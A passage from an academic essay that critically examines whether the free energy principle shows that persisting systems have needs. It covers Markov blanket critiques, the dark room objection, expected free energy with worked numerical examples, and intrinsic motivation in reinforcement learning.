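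Hohwy's strongest case is the temporary lapse, in which the dog still exists but has left its expected states. But an unusual state isn't always a mistake. During a fever, the brain raises the body's target temperature, and a dog may shiver to reach it. Fever is rare over a dog's life, but while it lasts, the dog's body regulates towards it. The standard could instead be what is probable *given an infection*. That would handle fever, but frequencies alone don't give a reason to count infection as a condition that changes the standard rather than as another departure from it.

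The problem of the sheep also applies here. If an animal regularly mistakes distant sheep for dogs, its mistakes are part of the behaviour that defines its model. Hohwy concedes in a footnote that the principle could allow a concept like dog-or-sheep if it helped to minimise free energy. His narrower claim may still be right, since a physical process can approximate a standard of good reasoning. Kiverstein and colleagues instead look for an organism's norms in how it produces itself and regulates its interactions with its surroundings.

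Hohwy excludes mechanical systems with a preset repertoire of actions, because the designer has already done the inference for them. He suggests that some artificial systems running active inference algorithms may have norms of their own, but leaves the question open.

Kypreos (2026), in *From Negentropy to Norms*, is more sceptical of the principle, which he regards as a descriptive account of how systems remain stable. He argues that what counts as good for an active inference agent depends on its prior preferences and on how the modeller specifies the model. Values can therefore enter the model as expectations someone has encoded, and he sees no clear path from the principle to higher-order norms such as morality.

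Kypreos proposes a rival theory, Kerdotism, in which agents weigh perceived gains against perceived losses. Deprivation increases the weight of a gain, so food matters more to a hungry animal. His claim that the free energy principle has no equivalent is too strong, because in the dog example surprisal rises with the square of the distance from normal temperature. Cooling by half a degree lowers surprisal by 21.9 nats if the dog starts two degrees too warm, but by only 9.4 if it starts one degree too warm.

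Kypreos's point about where norms come from still holds after this correction, and it also applies to his own theory. He accepts that the need to resist disorder "does not yield norms". He gets a "should" by defining action as behaviour guided by an end, and by treating persistence as an aim that anything must have to count as an agent. He supports this definition with an evolutionary argument that natural selection tends to eliminate behaviour that uses up resources without helping an organism to survive. If the argument works, it explains why organisms strive through their ancestry, which a steady-state density doesn't record. It would not apply to a machine merely because the machine persists, and Kypreos restricts his account of agency to living organisms.

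## Markov blankets: whether the mathematics covers everything that persists

Premise 3 applies only to systems with a Markov blanket. If some persisting things lack one, or have one and still don't fit the free energy description, the argument can't show that everything that persists has needs. Friston expected blankets to be common because most interactions are short-range. Distant things can then affect each other only through what lies between them, so he concluded that their states must be conditionally independent.

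### Influence and independence

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that Friston's papers define a blanket in two ways. The 2013 paper requires that external states not directly affect internal or active states, and that internal states not directly affect external or sensory ones. Later papers require internal and external states to be statistically independent given the blanket. Friston claimed in his 2019 monograph that the first condition implies the second, but Biehl and colleagues proved that neither implies the other.

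One counterexample from Biehl and colleagues has four variables: one external, one sensory, one active and one internal. Each returns towards zero by itself and receives its own random noise. The sensory and active variables affect each other and both of the remaining variables. The external variable affects only the sensory one, and the internal variable affects only the active one. The external and internal variables therefore don't affect each other directly, so the restriction on influence holds. But the steady-state density that Biehl and colleagues calculate implies that these two variables still have a correlation of about 0.15 given the values of both blanket variables.

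The correlation comes from the past. A moment ago, the sensory variable pushed the external and internal variables in the same direction, and both are still affected by it. The sensory variable has since changed, so you can't tell from its present value how strong the push was. The external variable therefore still gives some information about the internal one.

Biehl and colleagues divide the 2013 derivation into six steps and give counterexamples to three, even for systems that meet both definitions of a blanket:

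- Friston wrote the motion of internal and active states using only the slopes of surprisal along those same states. The Q term, which moves a system sideways between equally probable states, can make their motion depend on other slopes too.
- He asserted that internal states always encode some belief for which their motion lowers free energy. In some systems no such belief exists.
- He argued that this belief must match the exact posterior, because the divergence between them has a slope of zero. But if the slope is zero everywhere, the divergence is the same whatever the internal state is, and it can be constant and arbitrarily large.

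Without that last step, there is no reason to say the internal states have solved an inference problem. The critique undermines only the claim that agents minimising free energy arise wherever something persists. It doesn't affect models in which a researcher assumes from the start that an agent minimises free energy, so an engineer can build an active inference robot whether or not the derivation works.

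### What Friston conceded

Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*. They accept some criticisms but deny that any defeats the principle. They agree that restricted influence and independence don't generally imply each other, and they limit the principle to systems that have both. They call much of the critique "completely understandable" because early papers hadn't made this limit explicit. They acknowledge at least one technical error in the 2019 monograph.

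They reply that a system qualifies only if sideways flow does not link its internal and active states with the external and sensory ones. They suggest that an even stricter version of this condition "may be ubiquitous" where interactions are short-range, but they don't prove it.

They see no problem with the encoded belief differing from the exact posterior, since inference can be approximate. In their version, the belief depends on the *expected* internal state for a given blanket state. Biehl and colleagues object that the blanket state alone fixes this expected state. If the inside and outside are independent given the blanket, the actual internal state is no better a predictor of the outside than the blanket state is. A dog's brain would then have no information about the present weather beyond what its skin and muscles provide, so it is unclear why the belief should belong to the brain.

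The reply defends the mathematics by narrowing premise 3 from everything that persists to only those persisting systems that meet several separate conditions.

### How many systems qualify

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tested the conditions on weakly coupled linear systems, where each variable returns to a resting value, responds in proportion to the others and receives constant random noise. These are the simplest systems that can stay out of equilibrium as living things do, and one can calculate their statistics precisely. Aguilera and colleagues think conditions that fail here are unlikely to hold in more complex systems.

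Suppose there is one variable of each kind: external (y), sensory (s), active (a) and internal (x). C_ys is the strength with which s affects y, and ς² is the strength of the noise. The statistical link that remains between outside and inside, given the blanket, is then

H_yx = −(C_ys C_xs + C_ya C_xa) / 4ς²

plus smaller terms. An exact blanket requires this to be zero. Each product is nonzero if the same blanket state affects both sides. A dog's warm skin, for example, sends signals to its brain and also heats the air around it. The products could cancel, but for most combinations of strengths they don't.

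This failure can be small. If every influence has a strength of 0.1, each product contributes a correlation of about 0.0025. Aguilera and colleagues accept that very weakly coupled systems have approximate blankets.

The restriction on sideways flow is a more serious obstacle. If action affects the outside but the outside doesn't directly affect action, the sideways flow between them is approximately

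Q_ya = ½ς² C_ya

This is proportional to the influence of action itself and is zero only if action has no direct effect on the outside. A similar calculation rules out a direct effect of the senses on the inside. This leaves a chain from external to sensory to active to internal, in which each link must be equally strong in both directions. Biehl and colleagues derived a similar chain and questioned whether its middle variables should still be called "sensory" and "active".

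Agents don't usually fit this pattern. A dog's digging changes the soil much more than the soil changes the dog's digging. Aguilera and colleagues point out that this lopsided influence may be crucial to many living processes, because it helps create differences between inside and outside and regulate exchanges of matter and energy. Even a simple one-way loop, in which the outside affects the senses, the senses affect the inside, the inside affects action and action affects the outside, doesn't meet the conditions. It has an approximate blanket, but its sideways flow isn't zero. The version in Friston's reply places fewer limits on other links but still prohibits sideways flow between action and the outside. The conditions therefore exclude many of the systems that seem most likely to have needs.

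Aguilera and colleagues found a further problem with the derivation, even for systems that do qualify. The derivation takes the average change in a system over all the occasions when its blanket is in a particular state, and treats it as the change in the system's most likely state. But what a system does next also depends on how it reached its present state, and the averaging removes that history.

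In a simulated system with two external, two internal, one sensory and one active variable, the path that followed the free energy gradient drifted randomly, while the system's actual most likely state did not. In a two-variable example, the system spiralled towards its resting point although the average flow pointed away from it. With weak coupling, the two descriptions agreed only when there was no noise and the agent observed its surroundings without affecting them.

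Friston's later papers make the weaker claim that systems appear to perform inference only on average. Aguilera and colleagues compare this with saying that a population maximises its evolutionary fitness on average, which reveals little about what any one animal will do. It would be just as hard to infer a particular dog's needs from such an average.

### Whether local interactions are enough

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, grant that restricting influence doesn't guarantee a blanket. They show that one extra condition would secure a blanket in linear systems. The sideways flow linking each sensory state to the outside, multiplied by that state's statistical links to the inside, must sum to zero across the sensory states. In large systems with only local interactions, most of these links are absent, so they expect the sum to be zero with high probability.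 But they leave open whether real systems are local in the required way. Their argument seems most plausible for thick boundaries, where few blanket states are next to both the inside and the outside.

Other defenders also accepted parts of the critique. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, dispute its treatment of surprisal and free energy but credit it with helping researchers understand the principle's scope. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, finds two of the critique's main derivations largely correct. He considers the version of the principle based on steady states inappropriate for certain simple systems and conjectures that a version based on paths would cover them.

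In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) tested for blankets in a simulation of two chemicals that spread and react. One chemical forms spots that consume the other, grow, divide, compete and die. Pearson measured the average concentration in the core of each spot and in a ring just outside it, in about 96,000 observations, then calculated how much the core and ring concentrations revealed about each other.

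The dependence between inside and outside was 0.075 nats. Taking account of the flow of chemicals across the boundary raised it to 0.130, because the flow depends on the difference between the two sides. If we know that the concentration is three units higher inside than outside, learning that it is ten inside tells us that it is seven outside. Using the concentration at the boundary instead reduced the dependence, but only to 0.061.

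When Pearson used a thicker blanket, a band of the surrounding chemicals about as wide as a spot's radius, almost no dependence remained between the spot and whatever lay beyond the band. This supports the view that local interactions produce blankets of some thickness. But he found the same for disks of equal size placed in the gaps between spots, and they needed only a thinner band. A blanket of this kind therefore doesn't distinguish a spot that can die from a patch of its surroundings.

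Pearson tested one chemical model with one group of settings, and he summarised each side by a single average. The simulation also left out the random noise that Friston's derivation assumes. Pearson's result is a counterexample to the idea that a thing's visible boundary is automatically its Markov blanket, but it doesn't show how often the two differ in living organisms.

### A blanket in the model or in the world

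In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the literature confuses two concepts. As Pearson explains their distinction, the statistician's blanket is a pattern of independence in a probability distribution. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced it for networks of variables. Friston's blanket also restricts how influence flows within a system, and his followers often treat it as a boundary in the world, such as a cell membrane.

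Suppose a vet uses a model in which infection causes fever and fever causes shivering. Once the vet knows whether the dog has a fever, also knowing whether it has an infection doesn't help predict shivering. Fever is therefore a Markov blanket between infection and shivering in this model, but it isn't a physical boundary. If the vet revises the model so that infection can also cause shivering directly, fever is no longer the blanket, even though the dog hasn't changed.

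Whether something has needs can't depend on a modeller's choices in this way. One researcher might put the blanket around the dog, another around the dog and its owner, and a third around everything in the house. If a blanket in a model were enough, each researcher would create a new thing with a stake in its own survival just by choosing variables. A cell's membrane, by contrast, separates the cell from its surroundings whether or not anyone models it. Only a physical boundary like this could mark out a bearer of needs.

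Friston could reply that things contain smaller things, so several of these blankets could be real at once. That may be so, but deciding which ones are real would require evidence about the physical system. A physical boundary also isn't sufficient for need, since a balloon has a boundary but no needs. It doesn't guarantee the independence that the derivation requires, either. The boundary that identifies a thing can be in a different place from the blanket that supports a description in terms of beliefs, as with Pearson's spots.

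Pearson's simulation also shows how much a modeller can add. The chemical equations contain no beliefs, but he fitted a statistical model to the spots and calculated a variational free energy for them. This free energy mostly measured how unusual the flow across a spot's boundary was, although its rise before a spot divided and fall afterwards might suggest that it tracked something important to the spot.

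### Paths instead of steady states

In the doctoral thesis *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a former student of Friston's recalls realising early on that the free energy principle was "a physicist's intuition" without rigorous foundations. Part of the work to supply those foundations replaces steady states with paths, where a path is the whole sequence of states a system goes through over some period. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) presents a version that assigns probabilities to paths and doesn't assume that the system's statistics have settled.

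This makes independence much easier to obtain. Over each short interval, the restriction on influence lets one write the probability of the system's changes as a product:

p(changes in y and s | y, s, a) × p(changes in a and x | s, a, x)

Neither factor contains both the external state y and the internal state x. The probability of a whole path is the product of the factors for every interval, so it also splits into two factors, neither of which contains both x and y. So if the noise in each variable is independent, and the inside and outside start out independent, their paths are independent given the complete path of the blanket. The four-variable counterexample has a blanket in this sense, because the blanket's path includes the earlier values of the sensory variable, which affected both sides.

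The path version therefore answers the objection that restricted influence doesn't produce a blanket. It also allows lopsided influence, because the calculation doesn't restrict sideways flow, and it avoids the objection that organisms have no fixed characteristic states. But it doesn't establish the original claim about steady states. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) notes that systems with a blanket over paths generally don't have one in their steady-state distribution.

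The problem with averages is only partly solved. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) considers things large enough that their internal states always follow the most likely path. Their active states will then appear to minimise free energy. This removes the difficulty that noise causes, but only for things of this kind. The paper reserves the description of sentient behaviour for a narrower class of "strange" things, whose actions affect their internal states only through their senses.

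Models also remain distinct from physical boundaries. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection* defines an object's type by the statistics of its blanket's paths and acknowledges that this definition is specific to an environment. A dog moved from a house to a forest might therefore count as a different type of object, although its need for food would be the same.

Some researchers who design agents still use the older version. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) lists a steady-state density and a Markov blanket among its conditions. A steady-state density shows which states are probable, and one might take those states to be good for the system. The path version doesn't require such a density. A dog that recovers from poisoning and a dog that dies of it can each follow the most likely path from its starting state, so following that path isn't by itself evidence of a drive to survive.

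## Prior preferences: the dark room objection and expected free energy

The most likely path can end in death, so a modeller who wants an agent to avoid dying has to add something to the model. Active inference adds a prior preference, which gives high probability to the outcomes the agent seeks. The best-known objection to the free energy principle, the dark room problem, is about whether the principle could explain behaviour without such additions.

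### The dark room

An agent whose only aim was to avoid surprise could go into a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing would happen to surprise it. But dogs dig, play and chase things, and a dog shut in a dark room usually wants to get out.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeats the objection in a recent book and concludes that perception and action must have some purpose beyond reducing surprise. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a book review that quotes him, answers that surprise depends on the model, which differs between species and individuals.

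This answer goes back to *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), written as a conversation between an information theorist (Thornton), a physicist (Friston) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton presents a dilemma. If surprisal depends only on how often each sensation occurs, an agent does best to shut sensation out. If the agent can bring any interpretation of the world to its sensations, it no longer has reason to prefer the dark room, but the claim that agents reduce surprise then seems true by definition.

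Friston replies that the objection confuses H(s), the entropy of the sensations themselves, which is low in a dark room, with H(s | m), their average surprisal under the agent's model, m. In an invented example, a dog's model gives each of four everyday sights a probability of 24% and total darkness 4%. In a lit room where the dog sees the four sights equally often, its sensations have an entropy of 1.386 nats and an average surprisal of 1.427 nats. In the dark room, the entropy is zero but the average surprisal is 3.219 nats, so the dog lowers its surprisal by leaving for the lit room.

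If the model assigned darkness a probability of 96% and each sight 1%, the dog would do better to stay in the dark room. Friston accepts this, and points out that some animals have evolved to live in caves. He says that "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist", a tautology he calls deliberate. He compares it with fitness in evolutionary theory, which also describes the organisms that exist but is not a method for making them.

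*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, which supports Friston's position, distinguishes why agents don't seek out an empty environment from why they explore new ones. Friston's reply explains only the first. For example, a dog whose model favours four everyday sights has a reason to leave a dark room but no reason to look for a fifth sight.

### Where the expectations come from

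Thornton suspects that one can always find expectations to fit the behaviour. He imagines four robots, or "cambots", that film football matches. All four minimise surprise, but each assigns probabilities in its own way. A blob of pink pixels appears in the corner of the picture.

The first robot models pixels as the product of light falling on solid objects. Pink is rather unlikely under this model, and the robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second models the statistics of the image, under which blobs are the least surprising input, so it does nothing. The third expects texture and wanders through the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth has a model of football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

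Friston answers that only one possible model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. But a designer who wanted good footage would reject the second robot, which registers hardly any surprise but films nothing worth watching. That designer would be selecting for footage rather than for low surprise.

Clark first defends Friston by arguing that if only some robots survive and reproduce, selection will constrain how they measure surprise. But this requires specifying what job the robots are competing to do and over what period, and Clark can't see what in the theory determines either. Many different animals live in the same wood, and each avoids fatal surprises for a time, so he doubts that one of them is optimal. Friston replies that the job is to keep free energy low over time, because whatever does so for longer exists for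 longer.

Evolution favours animals whose expectations keep them alive, so survival explains why the animals have those expectations. One can't then use the expectations to show that anything that survives must want to survive.

### Predicting hunger

In 2020, Sun and Firestone revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem*, directing it at predictive processing, the theory that the mind's core aim is to reduce errors in its predictions. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein against the obvious reply that someone in a dark room would get hungry and leave. Klein had pointed out in 2018 that hunger in such a room is easy to predict: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". If a prediction of starvation comes true, eating would not have removed any prediction error.

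Friston answers that people also make predictions about themselves, including that they won't linger in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone agree that this would get someone out of the room, but they compare it with an explanation given by the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who held that reinforcement explains all behaviour. When people talked to themselves with nobody there to reward them, Skinner said they were reinforcing themselves. Noam Chomsky objected that either this is false or it fits anything a person could do. Sun and Firestone raise the same objection to self-prediction. One could say that people dance because they predict they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds.

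Self-predictions also need protection from revision by evidence. A thirsty person who predicts drinking can make the prediction true by finding water, or can give up the prediction, which is often easier. If nobody could revise a prediction such as "I drink when I'm thirsty", giving it up would be impossible. But people do go without water during a religious fast, or when they learn that the water is unsafe. One could add exceptions for these cases, but the exception for religious fasts would have to be learned. With enough exceptions, the prediction would describe what people do without explaining it.

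Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* that many of our predictions are usefully optimistic. During a famine the body keeps predicting adequate glucose, and the mismatch drives the search for food. How far a prediction resists evidence depends on its precision, or confidence (technically, the inverse of its variance). Some predictions about the body have high precision from birth, while other predictions gain it through habit or from parents and peers. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations temporarily have more precision than signals from the body. A child who sees herself as a maths whiz and then does badly may revise that expectation, so that something like a goal becomes more like a belief.

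This explains how a want can give way to evidence or to another want, which Sun and Firestone's unrevisable predictions couldn't do. But something still has to set the starting expectations and their precision. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that behaviour follows from reducing long-term error once one has defined an organism and its niche, and so given it initial expectations about the states it should inhabit. One therefore has to specify the organism's wants before deriving its behaviour.

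They also point out that ordinary psychology is circular in the same way when it says that people do charitable things because they want to act charitably. This is a fair defence of predictive processing as a theory of behaviour, since a theory can take some wants as given and still explain a great deal about how animals pursue them. But it doesn't support premise 5, which requires the wants to follow from persistence.

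Sun and Firestone call the appeal to optimism "elegant and even poetic" in their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*. One difficulty is that an agent can't treat every confident prediction as a goal. A dog that has been to the vet before may confidently predict an injection and still struggle to avoid it. Something has to distinguish predictions that are goals, such as a full stomach, from those that are only forecasts, such as the injection.

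Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) describe predictive processing as anti-Humean because it explains action by probabilistic beliefs alone. The view associated with David Hume is that action requires a desire as well as a belief. Many active inference models now use one distribution for the outcomes an agent predicts and another for those it prefers, and the second functions as a desire, whatever it is called.

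An agent with the right targets must also be able to act on them in time. In *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished note, Klein (2020) imagines opening the front door and seeing an elephant. If only prediction errors reach the higher levels of the brain, those levels have to work out from the errors what is there. With a one-bit error signal, right or wrong, they might need many guesses, like a parent offering a fussy toddler one food after another. A signal detailed enough to identify the elephant at once could simply have described the elephant. Klein accepts that prediction errors are efficient for some tasks, such as controlling movement. But survival problems are often urgent, and he thinks we can't assume that prediction errors are the better choice there.

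### Expected free energy, term by term

Active inference agents choose between plans by comparing their expected free energy, G. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, write it as three terms, which in slightly different notation are:

G = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[D(q(c | o) ‖ q(c))] − E[D(q(θ | o, c) ‖ q(θ))]

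Here E is an average over the outcomes the agent predicts if it follows the plan, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Lower scores are better.

- **Match to preferences.** The distribution p̃(o) holds the agent's prior preferences over observations. The first term is the average surprisal of the predicted observations under those preferences, so it is high when the plan leads to outcomes the agent doesn't want.
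- **Information about states.** The second term measures how far the agent expects its beliefs about hidden causes, c, to move when the observation arrives. It lowers G, so the agent favours plans that tell it what situation it is in.
- **Information about parameters.** The parameters, θ, are lasting features of the world, such as how often a certain place feels warm. The third term favours plans that teach the agent how the world works.

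The creature in the earlier example lives between a warm place, which feels warm 80% of the time, and a cold place, which feels warm 20% of the time. It now has a preference of 0.9 for feeling warm and 0.1 for feeling cold. If it goes to a place it knows is the warm one, the first term is −0.8 ln 0.9 − 0.2 ln 0.1, or 0.545. If it goes to a place it knows is the cold one, the first term is 1.863. It learns nothing in either case, so these are also the full scores, and it favours the warm place because the score there is lower. Swapping the preferences swaps the scores, so the creature then favours the cold place for the same reason.

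Now suppose the creature comes to a crossroads. One path leads to the warm place and the other to the cold, and it thinks each path equally likely to be the warm one. A mark on a stone shows which is which. Reading the mark moves its belief from one half to certainty, a divergence of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. While it reads, it feels warm half the time, which gives a first term of 1.204. (The creature is indifferent to what the mark shows, which adds the same constant to every plan, so the comparison can leave it out.)

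Finally, an unfamiliar place feels warm either 80% or 20% of the time, and the creature thinks both rates equally likely. It should gain 0.193 nats of information about the rate from one visit.

| Plan | Mismatch with preferences | Expected information | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the known warm place | 0.545 | 0 | 0.545 |
| Go to the known cold place | 1.863 | 0 | 1.863 |
| Read the mark at the crossroads | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
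| Stay there after reading it | 1.204 | 0 | 1.204 |
| Visit the unfamiliar place | 1.204 | 0.193 | 1.011 |

Reading the mark has the best score, slightly better than going straight to a place the creature knows is warm. Once the creature has read the mark, it can learn nothing more at the crossroads and does better to leave.

Agents of this kind usually choose each plan with a probability proportional to e^(−G), so they don't always take the best one. If the creature could choose only between the known warm and cold places, it would choose the warm one about 79% of the time. Kiverstein and colleagues call choosing actions in this way adaptive active inference, and distinguish it from the mere active inference one can attribute to a pair of swinging pendulums.

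The table suggests that a creature may leave the dark room either because it prefers something else or because it expects to learn something outside. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* credits expected free energy with solving the dark room problem, but its explanation is that humans, unlike bats, don't expect to spend long in the dark. This repeats Friston's 2012 reply and relies on the preferences in the first term. The information terms add a new reason to explore, one that doesn't depend on which outcomes the agent prefers.

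### Whether curiosity follows from the principle

In *Curious Inferences*, their reply to Sun and Firestone, Seth, Millidge and colleagues rely on this second answer. They argue that to keep prediction error low in the long run, an agent must reduce its uncertainty now, even if exploring temporarily raises its errors. They say the information terms arise from the mathematics and don't have to be added separately.

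The letter cites an earlier paper by three of its four authors that reached a less comfortable result. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) examines the usual argument for the formula. According to that argument, everything about an organism, including its choice of plans, must change to minimise free energy. The only consistent belief it can have about its own plans is therefore that they will minimise free energy in the future. This argument needs a definition of the free energy of the future, and expected free energy is only one candidate.

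Millidge and colleagues think a natural extension should keep two properties of variational free energy. It should measure the gap between the agent's updated beliefs and its model, and it should never be lower than the surprisal it stands in for. They define a quantity with both properties, the free energy of the future:

FEF = E[ln q(c | o) − ln p̃(o, c)]

Expected free energy uses q(c), the belief *before* the observation, where the free energy of the future uses q(c | o), the belief after it. This difference alone produces the curiosity. Subtracting the expected information from the free energy of the future gives exactly the expected free energy, so Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is there "by construction".

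The change also means that expected free energy is no longer an upper bound on expected surprisal. When the agent's updated beliefs are accurate, expected free energy is lower than expected surprisal by the amount of information the agent expects to gain. An agent that lowers its expected free energy by planning to learn more therefore widens the gap.

The creature at the crossroads behaves differently under the free energy of the future. With the same preferences and exact beliefs, this quantity equals the first column of figures in the table. It is 1.204 for reading the mark and 0.545 for going to the known warm place, so the creature goes to the warm place. Information counts neither for nor against a plan here, so Millidge and colleagues' claim that the quantity actively discourages exploration is too strong for this case.

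It is true, however, if the creature has an ordinary predictive model without preferences. The free energy of the future then equals the entropy of the observations the creature predicts. The warm and cold places both score 0.500. Reading the mark scores 1.386, because the creature can't predict what the mark will show. A room that always feels cold scores zero, which makes it the best choice. This room is equivalent to the dark room, and the creature chooses it by minimising a direct extension of variational free energy into the future.

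Another derivation, by Friston, Da Costa and Parr, starts from a nonequilibrium steady state and treats expected free energy as a special case of Gibbs free energy. Millidge and colleagues reply that one would then have to explain why agents should minimise Gibbs free energy. The derivation also relies on the steady-state density, in which Biehl, Aguilera and others found difficulties.

Their proposal, the free energy of the expected future, is the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it prefers. It contains the same information term as expected free energy, so the agent is still curious, and it gives a clearer rationale for that curiosity. But it treats preferences differently. Suppose the creature can choose between the warm place, which feels warm 80% of the time, and a sheltered spot that always feels warm. Expected free energy is 0.545 for the warm place and 0.105 for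 the shelter, so the creature takes the shelter, which has the lower score. With the free energy of the expected future, the scores are 0.044 and 0.105, so it takes the warm place, because by this measure 80% matches a preference of 90% more closely than 100% does.

The same 0.9 can therefore mean "as much warmth as possible" or "warmth nine times out of ten". An animal's need for warmth could fit either reading, since overheating is dangerous too. The free energy principle doesn't specify which formula an agent must use, so it leaves both readings open. Seth and colleagues suggest comparing the formulas with how agents behave, which seems the best way to decide.

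### Preferences as rewards

Minimising the first term of expected free energy is the same as maximising expected reward, if the reward for an observation is defined as ln p̃(o). Under this definition, the creature's preferences give feeling warm a reward 2.197 higher than feeling cold. A table of rewards can also be turned into preferences by exponentiating each reward and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. When no plan offers any information, an active inference agent and a reward maximiser rank their plans identically.

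In *Reward Maximization through Discrete Active Inference*, Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues worked out how far this agreement extends. They considered preferences sharpened without limit, so that reward outweighs everything else in the score. The standard scheme can then maximise reward when it plans one step ahead, but it may fail to when it plans further. This is because it scores each sequence of actions as if it were fixed in advance, ignoring how the agent could use information it picks up on the way. A recursive scheme called sophisticated inference considers what the agent would do after each possible observation, and can maximise reward over any finite number of steps.

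A creature that plans in this recursive way doesn't need a separate term for curiosity to value information it can use. At the crossroads, even if it wants only warmth, it will read the mark too, because it can then take the right path, for a score of 0.545 on its next step, whereas a blind choice would score 1.204.

Expected free energy also gives information value for its own sake. Reading the mark would be worth 0.693 nats even if both paths were closed. Whether the creature reads it depends on the strength of its preferences. If we sharpen them from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.99 and 0.01, staying in the known warm place scores 0.929 and reading the mark scores 1.614. The lower score is better, so the creature stays warm and doesn't read the mark. Whoever sets the strength of a preference therefore also decides how much comfort the creature will give up to learn something.

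### Other built-in motives

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, researchers have long looked for intrinsic rewards, which an agent can calculate from its own experience without anyone scoring its performance. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl and colleagues, 2018) showed that an agent can form beliefs and predictions as it does in active inference but pursue one of these other objectives instead of expected free energy. Millidge and colleagues welcome that freedom. It also means that making an agent seek information is one design option among several.

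One alternative rewards an agent for prediction errors. This gets it out of a dark room but can leave it stuck in front of a noisy television, because random static is always unpredictable. Rewarding information gain instead avoids this problem. Suppose the creature can visit either a place that it knows feels warm half the time, at random, or the unfamiliar place, which feels warm either 80% or 20% of the time. Its expected surprisal is 0.693 in both. In the familiar place, it can't reduce any of that uncertainty. In the unfamiliar place, 0.500 would remain even if the creature knew the rate, and the other 0.193 is the information about the rate that it can expect to gain from a visit.

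Furutanpey and Dustdar build an agent around this difference. They give it no preferences, so the first term of expected free energy is the same for every plan and drops out. They also leave out the information about states, so only the information about parameters remains. They add a penalty for randomness that learning can't remove, and acknowledge that this penalty isn't part of the standard formula.

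Furutanpey and Dustdar describe two small grid worlds where a single motive tends to fail. In one, the agent should catch butterflies, and an agent that seeks prediction errors is drawn to their random movement. In the other, the agent should find the exit of a maze, but an agent that minimises surprise has no reason to move. They want one agent to succeed in both worlds with the same settings.

Such an agent would leave a dark room if it had something to learn outside. Once it had learned what it could, its actions would differ only in the penalty, so it would favour the quietest place it could find, which might be the room it started in. In a world with a limited amount to learn, curiosity without preferences can delay the dark room problem but not remove it.

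A third motive is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's choice of action can determine what happens next. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent on a grid that can move up, down, left or right. In the centre, each move leads to a different square, so its empowerment is 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent in place, so it would have three possible outcomes and about 1.6 bits. An agent with this motive therefore avoids corners, but it may settle in a small area with plenty of squares to move between. Warmth makes no difference to it unless cold restricts its movements.

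Belikov reviews several such motives and finds that each fails in characteristic ways. He proposes an experiment that limits energy, so that an agent can't sustain habits it could otherwise keep up forever. The pressure to do something useful would then come from the environment the experimenter builds, and the intrinsic reward would only influence how the agent responds to it.

### Who supplies the preferences

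Once an agent has preferences, the formalism puts comfort and knowledge on one scale and shows how the agent can choose between plans whose results are uncertain. But every calculation works equally well with the preferences swapped. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the similar point that, without preferences, minimising free energy amounts to forming accurate beliefs about the environment. That may be enough for a person in a laboratory who has to judge which way some dots are moving and doesn't care about the answer, but it isn't enough for an animal that has to eat.

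In animals, evolution supplies the most basic preferences. Belikov observes that nature doesn't define a reward function for organisms, so evolution must have given them some kind of intrinsic preferences. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* notes that natural selection can instil aversions to low blood sugar and dehydration, for example, while experience shapes other priors. An artificial agent has no evolutionary history unless someone simulates one. Its preferences come from its designer, data the designer chose, or a learning rule the designer wrote.

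Preferences can also change while the underlying need stays the same. In *How Stress Can Change Our Deepest Preferences*, Hartwig, Bhat and Peters (2022) try to explain why many people stop reacting to a stress they have met before. In an experiment they describe, participants took the same stressful social test on five consecutive days. In those who got used to it, the stress hormone cortisol rose steeply the first time and hardly at all afterwards. Hartwig and colleagues propose that such people lower the precision of their goals, so that outcomes they once found unacceptable, such as poverty or low social status, become tolerable. This remains a hypothesis, supported by a model with two worked examples and by evidence that habituation and goals involve the same part of the brain.

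The creature can also lower its expected free energy by coming to want less. If its preferences loosen from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the score of the cold place falls from 1.863 to 0.835, while the warm place barely changes, from 0.545 to 0.592. When the creature chooses between them, it now treats the cold place as only a little worse than the warm one, but if the cold was killing it before, it still is. A modeller who read the creature's needs off its preferences would conclude that it had stopped needing to be warm.

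## Whether the principle can be false, and what follows for claims of need

A claim about what a particular creature needs can be false, but it is less clear whether the free energy principle can be. Critics say that the principle is true by definition, that no observation could refute it, and that it fits everything and so explains nothing in particular. People often treat these three complaints as one, although each can hold without the others.

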